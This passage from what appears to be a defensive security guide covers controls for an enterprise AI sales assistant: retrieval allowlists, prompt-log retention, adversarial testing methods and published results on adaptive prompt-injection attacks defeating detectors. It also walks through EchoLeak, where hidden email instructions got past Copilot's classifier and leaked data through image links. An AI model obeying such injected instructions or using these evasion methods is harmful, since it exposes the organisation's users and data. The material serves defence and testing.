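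A source allowlist would have stopped this attack. The company could allow the assistant to take policies only from the sales operations team's folder, and keep each customer's attachments in a store that the application searches only for requests about that customer. The attacker's PDF could still mislead the assistant about the attacker's own order, but it couldn't affect other customers' discounts.

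The application should also record each chunk's source and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Software can then reject a chunk that somebody has altered. If each answer also shows its sources, the representative can see that the "policy" came from a stranger's PDF, and investigators can find every answer that used it. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that an attacker with direct access to the store can change what the model retrieves without touching the source documents, so only the program that loads documents should be able to write to the store.

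Allowlists fail when an attacker takes over an approved source, or when an employee copies a bad document into one. Human review can catch some of these cases. Reviewers should see the plain text that the application extracts as well as the formatted page, where white text on a white background is invisible. But at two minutes each, 2,000 attachments a day would take 67 hours to review, so it makes sense to review only documents that can affect many people, such as policies and price lists.

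Memory needs similar rules. The fraudster in the Talos logs in effect poisoned the tool's memory by saving a note that all targets were "pre-approved". The sales assistant could save only preferences the representative has typed herself, never text from a document. It could delete them after a month, and it should not treat a saved note as proof of approval.

### Prompt logs

Detection and data governance conflict over logs. The text investigators need to check an alert may contain customers' details, employees' health problems or passwords, so the log becomes another place this information can leak from.

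SecureFlag says that logs often have weaker access controls than the system they monitor. It recounts an incident from OWASP's guide in which engineers turned on debug mode to investigate an unstable agent and logged customer data, system prompts and OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let software act for a user. Anyone with access to the log could read this data without a jailbreak.

**Retention** periods affect how much logged text an attacker could steal. The service in the earlier example has 100,000 exchanges and 68 alerts a day. If it keeps all text for 90 days, the log holds 9 million exchanges. If it keeps all text for a week, and the full session around each alert for 90 days, the log holds at most about 820,000, assuming 20 exchanges per session. The shorter period makes it harder to reconstruct an attack that developed slowly and raised no alert. Keeping detector scores,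 tool names and document identifiers for longer, without the text, preserves part of the record.

**Redaction** removes sensitive details before storage. The detector should score the original text first, because redaction may delete the evidence. If a hidden instruction tells the assistant to send records to an outside address, the investigator needs that address. A consistent placeholder such as "outside address 1" lets log readers see that the same address appeared in three PDFs without seeing the address itself. The real address can be kept in a separate, more restricted file. The company should delete passwords and access tokens rather than keep them in that file, and issue new ones.

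Fewer people should have access to logged prompts and replies than to ordinary system logs. Microsoft has an administrator role whose holders can edit data loss prevention (DLP) rules for Copilot but cannot read prompts or replies. A company could limit its analysts in a similar way, showing them the detection score, tool calls and document names first and letting them open the text only for a recorded reason. Staff who fear that their manager will browse their questions may go back to unapproved chatbots.

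**Outside detection services** also receive the text they check. The OWASP AI Exchange points out that a hosted model needs readable input, and the same is true of a hosted detector. The Exchange suggests asking a provider where the model runs, what the provider logs, who or what monitors the logs, how long the provider keeps them and whether it trains on them. A "private instance" may be only a private connection to a shared model. A court can also override a provider's promise to delete logs, as when one required OpenAI to retain them for a time.

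The company can avoid sharing text by running a small classifier on its own machines, though it may have to accept lower accuracy. It could also scan everything locally and send only uncertain cases to an outside service, with names and account numbers removed. If 5% of exchanges are uncertain, the service receives 5,000 a day instead of 100,000. Neither approach makes the company's own log safe. The OWASP AI Exchange also says that a vendor may protect data better than its customer can.

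### What governance misses

Labels are never complete, because people forget to apply them and old files may predate the scheme. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep sensitive but unlabelled items out of answers from Cowork, one of Microsoft's Copilot tools, with release estimated for January 2027. The control relies on software having already classified an item as sensitive, so it will not exclude sensitive items that the software failed to identify.

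Cleaning up permissions is slow. A company with 5,000 shared folders would need more than 800 hours to review them at ten minutes each, and people would keep sharing new ones. The company can start with folders that are open to all staff and those that hold pay, legal or customer data.

Even when labels and permissions are correct, an assistant can reveal a secret by inference, which means working it out from facts the user is allowed to see. Suppose a region has two representatives, and both can read a report that gives the region's total commission as £31,000. If one of them earned £14,000, the assistant can calculate that the other earned £17,000 without opening a forbidden file. *Permit* (2026) notes that filters on documents or fields give only limited guarantees about how a model uses the information it receives.

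Researchers are trying to enforce permissions inside the model. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model's activations towards answers that suit the user's permissions. The method cut violations by up to 86.5% but did not eliminate them, and like a probe it requires access to the model's internals. Other defences hide whether a particular document is in the store, or add random noise to protect individual details. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that such protections commonly make the system slower or less useful. A simpler option for the commission report is for the company to stop publishing totals for groups of fewer than, say, five people.

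## Adversarial testing: measuring whether the other controls hold

A control can look right in the settings and still fail in use, as Copilot's rule for confidential emails did in two folders. Testers look for such failures by attacking the assistant as a stranger or a dishonest employee might. They have four main methods:

- **A fixed set of known attacks.** Testers send the same stored prompts and documents each time. This is cheap and repeatable, so it shows whether a change has made the assistant weaker. It measures resistance to attacks that somebody has already found.
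- **Automated search.** A program writes an attack, observes the assistant's response, changes the attack and tries again, often hundreds of times. This measures resistance to an adaptive attacker, within the limits of the program and its budget.
- **Human red teaming.** People adapt their attacks by hand. This measures what those people can achieve in the time they have, so the result depends heavily on their skill.
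- **Assumed-compromise testing.** Testers skip the persuasion and dictate the model's output themselves. This measures what a deceived model could reach, but not how easily anyone could deceive it.

Fixed sets of attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing attack on the AgentDojo benchmark hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red teamers then used some of the benchmark's office tasks to develop new attacks for that model. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time on office tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked on travel, banking and Slack tasks, which the red teamers had not used in development.

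### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

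Nasr and colleagues' attacks all repeat the same loop of proposing some text, scoring how well it worked, and using the most promising versions to propose new ones. They ran the loop in four ways. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose tokens that make the forbidden output more likely. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking LLM by rewarding it for better attacks. Search keeps a pool of attacks and has an LLM rewrite the promising ones. The fourth way was an online contest, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. The researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence, so most defences faced only one or two of the four.

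| Type of defence | Defences | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tried, and 96% |
| Filtering detectors | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor, PIGuard | At least 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
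| A check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tried; 76% to 95% |

Spotlighting marks the trusted text in a prompt and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, and the search attack raised that to more than 95%. Both success rates depend on the model. The 1% comes from a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack beat Spotlighting 28% of the time. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting, 69% against Prompt Sandwiching and 75% with no defence.

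MELON runs the agent twice, with the user's request replaced in the second run by a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from injected text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time on one model when the attacking LLM wasn't told how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when it was. Keeping such a check secret therefore gives a company only a little extra protection.

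The detectors in the study include two that appeared earlier, Google's Model Armor and Meta's Prompt Guard. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
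| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard is the clearest example of why a fixed attack is a poor test. It stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search beat it in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard also almost halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office messages, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks.

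As a group, the human contestants did better than the search program. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the program attempted once. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

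Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other designs that plan before reading untrusted text, because in most of the chosen scenarios the attack could not have changed the plan and so would have failed. They add that a fair test would use tasks in which the plan has to depend on the data.

### Is the attacker in these tests too strong?

Few companies face an attacker like this one. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power, gave the search program each detector's confidence score, and tested the defences one at a time. A stranger who emails a PDF to the sales assistant sees no score and may never learn whether the attack worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 similarly says of the company's own adaptive tests that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that each extra attempt makes detection more likely.

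Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design and has plenty of resources. A defence can legitimately rely on attackers' limited computing power if breaking it would take more than anyone has, as with good encryption, but not if it fails after 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors. The paper's figures also suggest that many of the attacks needed little computing, since the typical successful search against a detector in the table took between 21 and 46 queries. An attacker could run those queries against a private copy of the same detector and send the company only the finished attack.

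They also tested defences in combination and report that their attacks kept working against several guardrails at once. A second layer helped, but most attacks still succeeded. The search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, 82% when Model Armor also screened its inputs, and 64% when PIGuard did so instead. Luo and Han's combined detectors did far better, but they were tested on attacks that had not been adapted to them.

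The reply is convincing about detectors and prompts, but it doesn't extend to a whole security programme, because none of the 12 defences limits the agent's permissions.

### What public competitions have found

Competitions test the same models against many human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models across 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Instructions hidden in outside data worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for messages typed into the chat. The organisers then tried 4,700 of the strong attacks on 19 models. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries.

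The online arena mentioned earlier, with 272,000 attempts on 13 models, was a later competition from the same organiser, Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that its 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times. In nearly all the scenarios, the attacker had to hide the attack from the user as well as cause the harm. In one, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out. The summary looks normal to the user. A tester who reads only the agent's replies would miss this, so most scenarios also used software to check its tool calls.

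Attackers had the lowest success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or about a third. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and attackers broke all 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, which suggests that the attackers were not running out of ideas.

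Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit on what a single injected message could do, because contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Real attackers would need to find that out. However, contestants could not continue an attack over several turns.

In the competition, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that collects its test attacks from old or weak models will therefore get results that make a strong model look more secure than it is. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks.

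Newer models do much better against attacks saved from these competitions. Anthropic reports that 1.0% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 tries, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. However, the attacks were a fixed set, and Anthropic warns against relying on fixed sets.

### How the number of tries changes the result

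An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try has the same chance of success, p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try succeeds with probability p, an attacker fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. With a 5% chance per try, the attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 92% chance in 50. Even a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

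The formula usually overstates the average across many goals, because some goals are harder than others. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance per try on half of the goals and no chance on the rest. The average is 5%, but after 50 tries the attacker has achieved about 50% of the goals, rather than the 92% the formula gives. Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same effect. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would predict 38% with ten tries and 99% with 100.

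*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a pattern that fits such data better. When researchers averaged jailbreak success over many prompts, the negative logarithm of the average fell as a power of the number of tries, so each tenfold increase in tries divides that logarithm by about the same number. For Opus 4.5, the divisor is 2.8 between one try and ten, and 2.4 between ten and 100. A company can use the pattern to roughly estimate success rates for more tries than it can run, but measuring at several numbers of tries is safer than calculating from one.

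A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, even when the request is undisguised. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small older model, in plain words and at an ordinary randomness setting. An LLM judge counted no successes when each request was tried once, but at least one success for half of the requests when each was tried 100 times.

Attack success also depends on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, or 57.1% with 200 attempts and extra safeguards.

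### What a test report has to state

How testers judge success can change a result more than the attack does. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96% when they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when an LLM judge looked for a useful answer. In 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

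The number and arrangement of tries can even reverse a ranking. One attack led another by 64% to 32% in Nguyen and colleagues' original set-up. After they gave both the same maximum of five replies, it trailed by 16% to 66%. For a reader to interpret a success rate, the report needs to state:

- what counted as success, who or what judged it, and how often a person agreed with the judge
- the number of goals, the tries allowed for each, and whether the rate counts goals or individual tries
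- what the attacker knew and could see, such as the system prompt or the detector's score
- whether the attacker could adapt, and how much time or computing it used
- the versions and settings of the model, prompt, tools and detectors
- the success rate for the same requests without an attack, using the same number of tries
- the effect of the defences on ordinary work
- separate results for each kind of harm

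In CAISI's tests of five injected tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 80% within 25 tries. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal a user's five largest files and demand a ransom. An average gives these tasks equal weight, although a low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high rate on the email task.

A measured success rate of zero also needs a margin of error. If 100 hostile PDFs all fail, the true success rate for similar PDFs could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The margin doesn't account for a cleverer attacker. Willison (2026) made this point about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed, and still advised against running any system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

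Companies can't always get these details from a model provider. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt injection results over several attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection results for Gemini. A company comparing the three would have to run its own tests.

### Assuming the model is already compromised

Harang and Lynch (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk by two members of the chipmaker NVIDIA's AI red team, advise developers to treat the LLM behind an agent as something an attacker may control. An assumed-compromise test turns that advice into a measurement. For the sales assistant, it could work like this:

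1. Testers copy the assistant into a test environment with the real permission rules and invented customer records. Each record contains a unique phrase, so that they can recognise it if it turns up in an email or a log.
2. They replace the model with a short program that outputs any tool call they choose. The rest of the software handles that output exactly as it would handle the model's.
3. They sign in as an ordinary representative and work through the tools. They request her own customer's record, a colleague's customer, the payroll file and an email to an unknown address.
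4. They try sequences of calls. Opening Acme's record and emailing another customer may each be allowed, but emailing Acme's prices to that customer is a leak. A rule that checks one call at a time may miss it.
5. For each call, they record what data came back, what action went through, whether the software asked a person first, and whether anything raised an alert.

The test produces a list of the data and actions within reach rather than a success rate. The permission rules are deterministic, so one try per call is normally enough, and the test can cover far more cases than a jailbreak test. Eight tools, five staff roles and ten target records make 400 combinations, which a program could run in minutes. Testers should repeat some of them with the permission server switched off to check that the tools then reject every call.

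The same method tests data governance. The program can run a long list of searches as each kind of employee and collect every document that the application would place in the prompt. This could find the overshared "Planning" spreadsheet before an employee does.

A design such as CaMeL needs two versions of the test. In the first, testers dictate the output of the LLM that reads untrusted text to find out what a hostile PDF could do. In the second, they also dictate the plan to find out what the permissions would still prevent if the planning LLM failed too.

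An assumed-compromise test can't measure how likely an attack is or show what the real model would do when no one is attacking it. Like the permissions themselves, it doesn't cover harmful text or wrong answers. The law firm ZwillGen observes that agents combine their capabilities in ways testers don't ask for or expect, and recommends examining what the architecture permits when an agent meets an obstacle. Testers can do this by giving the real model an ordinary task, blocking the obvious way to finish it and watching what it tries next.

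### Sending each finding to the right control

A finding is useful only if it reaches somebody who can fix the cause. The kind of failure usually indicates which control to change:

| What the testers found | What to fix |
|---|---|
| The assistant opened a colleague's customer record | Access control: pass the representative's identity to the database |
| The assistant emailed prices to an address in a PDF | Access control: limit recipients to the customer's account |
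| An ordinary question returned a list of redundancies | Data governance: correct the folder's permissions |
| A stranger's PDF supplied the discount policy | Data governance: restrict the sources for policies |
| The model wrote malware in the chat window | Detection: scan replies, and report the jailbreak to the model provider |
| Forty refused tool calls raised no alert | Detection: monitor the whole session |

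Some tools do part of the sorting. IBM's red-teaming tool for agents labels each attack with the matching OWASP risks, such as prompt injection or excessive agency. The label describes only the risk, so the company still has to decide which team is responsible for the fix.

Many attacks succeed because two controls fail. If a hostile PDF makes the assistant email a record to a stranger, the detector missed the PDF and the mail tool accepted the address. Restricting which addresses the mail tool accepts stops every version of the attack that needs an outside address. Training the detector to recognise that PDF is the quickest response, but it may stop little more than the same wording. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained on collections of past attacks still failed against new ones.

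After the fix, testers should try new variations as well as the original attack. If the company decides not to fix a weakness, it should record who accepted the remaining risk.

### What the testing tools cover

Open-source tools automate much of the work of running fixed attacks and searching for new ones. NVIDIA's garak scans a model with a large library of known attacks, including jailbreak prompts, disguised requests and attempts to extract training data, and reports how often each kind worked. With Microsoft's PyRIT, testers assemble their own attacks by choosing the goals, the ways of altering the text, the method for carrying an attack through one or many messages, and a scorer to judge the replies.

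Promptfoo, another open-source tool, focuses more on agents. Its *How to red team LLM Agents* covers unauthorised access and privilege escalation, in which a user gains permissions they should not have. For coding agents, it points to tests that try to read secrets or files outside a sandbox.

General tools don't include the company's access rules, such as which representatives may see Acme's record. The company has to supply the expected answers for these tests, and it will probably have to write its own assumed-compromise tests. It should also read a sample of the results, because a program that searches for high scores can get them without a real attack. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, their attacking LLM learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase.

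### When to test again

A test result applies to the system that the testers attacked, so a company should retest after a change to any of four things:

- **The model.** A new version can be much stronger or weaker. On a single set of saved attacks, Dziemian and colleagues measured success rates of 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Testers should include any fallback model. When Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, Anthropic's safeguards passed about half of the runs to an older model.
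- **The prompt.** A new system prompt calls for the fixed attacks and a set of ordinary tasks. Spotlighting only adds markers and instructions, yet it cut the share of tasks that Llama 3.3 completed from 57% to 39%.
- **The tools.** A new tool needs its own assumed-compromise test, including in sequence with the existing tools. A calendar tool that can invite outsiders may give an attacker a way to send data that the mail tool would block.
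- **The data.** A new document store, or a change to who can open an old one, calls for the retrieval check on each staff role.

Attackers also improve while the system stays the same, so some tests should run on a schedule. A company could run its fixed attacks and permission checks automatically before every release. Search and human red teaming cost more, so it might save them for major changes and perhaps once or twice a year in between. Once the company has fixed the weakness that a successful attack exploited, it should add that attack to the fixed set. The testers should withhold some attacks from the people who tune the detectors, or the detectors may end up tuned only to the test attacks.

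## How the controls work together and fail together

Tests show how often attacks get past a detector and what a deceived model could then reach. A company can combine the two measurements in a rough estimate of what attacks will cost:

expected loss = attempts × (1 − share detected) × chance that the needed data or action is reachable × loss per success

Suppose attackers send the sales assistant 100 hostile PDFs in a year. The detector stops 90 of them, and half of the PDFs contain instructions that the assistant's permissions allow it to carry out. Ten PDFs get past the detector and five succeed. If each success costs £20,000, the expected loss is £100,000.

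An adaptive attacker might cut the share detected from 90% to 10%. Tighter permissions might cut the chance of reach from 0.5 to 0.05. The number of successful attacks would then be:

| Chance of reach | 90% detected | 10% detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Tighter permissions reduce successful attacks tenfold in both columns, but they prevent about 40 attacks when the detector is failing and only four or five when it is working. The company has slightly fewer successful attacks with tight permissions and a failing detector than with loose permissions and a good detector.

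The other controls affect the estimate too. Blocking a hostile sender reduces the number of attempts. Data governance reduces the chance of reach by keeping files away from the assistant, and the loss per success by sending the model three fields of a customer record instead of 60. Adversarial testing provides evidence for the two middle terms, which would otherwise be guesses.

The estimate is crude. An attack counts as "detected" only if it is stopped in time, so an alert that an analyst reads the next morning doesn't qualify. The formula assumes that every attack the detector misses will deceive the model, which is too pessimistic for a strong model. It also treats the number of attempts as fixed, although attackers who fail usually try again. For a jailbreak that only makes the model write forbidden text, the chance of reach is 1 whatever the permissions are. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang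 propose a broader set of factors, including how well the organisation could reconstruct an attack afterwards, but don't say how to combine them into a number.

### Independent and shared failures

Multiplying the terms is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attack the detector misses is no more likely than any other to ask for something the assistant can reach. If the ten undetected PDFs all came from a former employee who knew exactly which records the assistant can open, all ten might succeed instead of five. The formula should therefore use the chance that an attack missed by the detector asks for something within reach.

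Two detectors that work in similar ways are especially unlikely to fail independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two LLM judges from the same company each missed 10.5% of them. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% (0.105 × 0.105) expected if their misses were independent. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

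Yang also paired one of those judges with 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The rules alone missed 13.4%, slightly more than the second judge. But the rules and the judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

The judges' misses overlapped partly because the same actions were hard for different judges to classify. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap beyond chance, depending on how Yang measured it. A DeepSeek model shared about as many misses with the other judges as judges from a single company shared with each other, so using a judge from a different company did not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a similar finding in software engineering from long before LLMs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification.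 The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes.

Stacked classifiers can be weaker than their separate scores suggest. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) expected 47% of attacks to get past a stack of six safeguards, but 57% did. Another detector can still help if it misses different attacks from the others, as in the combinations that Luo and Han recommend. A company should therefore test what a new detector adds to the ones it already has. When Yang added a set of cloud-computing rules to the original 174, the rules' own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

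Yang's fixed rules depend on how an action is written, unlike permission checks. They missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of mostly cloud-computing tasks that they weren't designed for. No attacker was adapting to the rules or judges, and the sample was too small to prove that the two fail independently. The case for permission checks rests more on how they work than on these results. They don't process the PDF, so wording that gets past a classifier has no effect on them.

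A company can lose this advantage by making one control depend on another. For example, it might disable the assistant's mail tool when a detector flags a PDF. This is a sensible extra precaution, but if nothing else restricts the mail tool, the restriction fails whenever the detector does. Similarly, if an LLM labels incoming files and an access rule relies on those labels, text hidden in a file could defeat both. An outage can also disable two controls at once if they run on the same server and the application lets requests through when it gets no reply.

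### EchoLeak, control by control

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network, according to Microsoft's advisory text as reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The attack needed no click from the victim, and Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The security company Aim Security reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published the advisory in June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

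An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into an image link in its reply, and the employee's browser then loaded the image.

Copilot had a classifier to keep prompt injections away from the model. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, so the email looked much like ordinary office mail. Retraining the classifier might have caught that email, but an attacker could have written another. Keeping outside email out of any prompt that contains internal documents, unless the user asks for it, would have been more reliable.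 Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, say that the attack then "fails by design". The change would also make Copilot less useful, because an employee preparing for a meeting may well want a customer's emails and the internal notes in one answer.

Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chats, and Ravia says that anything in the prompt could leak, including earlier parts of the conversation. Copilot enforced the employee's permissions throughout, but it did not check whether the sender of the email was allowed to see the documents. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant retrieve only what everyone involved may read, which would have left the attacker with nothing confidential to take. Correcting the permissions on overshared folders would not have stopped the attack, but it would have reduced the loss.

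Two deterministic controls should have stopped the data from leaving. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies, but it missed links written in a less common format. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. A filter that allowed only approved destinations, however the link was written, would have prevented this leak. Stopping the Microsoft service from contacting outside addresses would also have prevented it, although the reply could still have contained a link for the employee to click.

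The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so nothing in the reply pointed to the attacker. If ordinary software had listed the retrieved documents beside the reply, the model could not have left the email out. The list wouldn't have stopped the leak, but it would have helped investigators find the cause.

The classifier, the filter and the list of approved sites each had a separate gap, so the classifier's failure did not cause the other two. The researchers kept looking until they had found a way past all of them. Independent controls make an attacker do more work, but a small number from the formula is little reassurance once someone has found every gap. For this email, the share detected was zero, and the chance of reach was close to 1 for anything that Copilot retrieved.

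It is less certain which single change would have been enough. Reddy and Gujral map eight defences against the steps of the attack. They credit network restrictions and human review, but not the separation of outside and internal text, with stopping the automatic leak. This seems to conflict with their statement that the attack fails when outside email is kept away from internal questions. The mapping is theoretical, since they did not reproduce the attack.

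Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the Copilot attack, so customers could only have limited what Copilot could retrieve. A similar attack, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), ShadowLeak sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and computer logs might have contained no trace of it.

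The provider could have looked for the gaps that let data out without writing any prompt injections. In an assumed-compromise test, testers would dictate the model's replies, including links and images in every format the chat window accepts, then check which ones cause a request to an outside server. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it uses deterministic controls to block known methods of stealing data. EchoLeak used a variation on a known method, so these tests need to include formats that no attacker has used yet.

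### What each control supplies to the others

EchoLeak shows controls failing one after another, but in normal use each also produces information that improves the rest. In the sales assistant, the exchanges might look like this:

| From | To detection | To access control | To data governance | To adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | | Alerts showing access that a task didn't need | Senders and documents that often trigger flags | Real attacks to replay |
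| Access control | User identities for alerts, and refused calls as warning signs | | The identity needed to check rights on a document | A list of what each role should be able to do |
| Data governance | Labels showing which alerts involve sensitive data | Records that need narrower rules or approval | | The location of sensitive data |
| Adversarial testing | Catch rates and false alarms at each threshold | Tool calls that should have failed | Files that too many people can open | |

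Labels help an analyst choose between alerts with the same score. If PDFs in two sessions each score 0.6, the analyst can review the session that opened a "Highly Confidential" contract before the one that opened only the public price list.

Even a false alarm can reveal a permission that is too broad. An analyst might investigate a flagged session and find that the customer's PDF was harmless but oddly worded. If the log also shows that the assistant looked up customers in another region without being blocked, the company has found a permission to remove.

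Permissions also affect where the detector's threshold should be. In the earlier example of a service with 20 attacks a day, a lower threshold caught one more attack and produced 950 more false alarms each day. At five minutes each, those alarms take 79 hours to review, which costs about £3,200 at £40 an hour. Suppose an attack that gets past the detector has a 0.5 chance of reaching what it needs and costs £10,000 if it does. Catching one more attack then saves £5,000 on average, so the lower threshold is worthwhile. If tighter permissions cut that chance to 0.05, the saving falls to £500 and the lower threshold costs more than it saves.

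These costs are invented, and they leave out the time users lose to false alarms. But they show why a company should reconsider its detection thresholds after it changes an assistant's permissions. An assistant that can do less harm can often run with a less sensitive detector, so its users will see fewer false alarms.

### Where the controls conflict

A company can ease the conflict over prompt logs by keeping hashes of the prompts, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list as worth logging. If the same hostile prompt appears in three sessions, the hashes match, so an analyst can connect the sessions without the company storing the prompt. The hashes no longer match if the attacker changes a word, so they can't replace the full text around an alert.

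A detector that scans every document the sales and human resources teams use has wider access than any employee on either team. If it runs under one account that can open everything, that account becomes a valuable target. The company can avoid this by having the application send the detector only the text about to enter a prompt, and by giving the detector no tools and no access to the document store.

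The same people often have to handle both alerts and approval requests. Lowering a detector's threshold can therefore weaken access control, if the extra alerts leave reviewers less time to read the assistant's requests to send email. A detector's measured performance can also depend heavily on whether someone is free to handle its referrals. In Yang's test, one judge, GPT-5.5, missed only 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a referral to a human counted as a catch, but 9.8% if it didn't. A company with nobody free to handle referrals should expect a miss rate closer to the second figure.

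Safeguards running together can refuse more harmless prompts than separate tests would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards on harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. Between them, the safeguards refused 60% of the prompts when each ran alone and 83% when all seven ran together. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the model's answer, which affected what the others did. The stack protected an old, small model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Employees who meet that many refusals are likely to go back to unapproved chatbots.

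Testing can interfere with detection as well. Simulated attacks fill the alert queue and may lead the company to suspend a tester's account. Exempting testers from the detector avoids the disruption, but anyone who takes over an exempt account can then attack undetected. It is safer to mark the test accounts, let the detector score them as usual and keep their alerts out of the production statistics.

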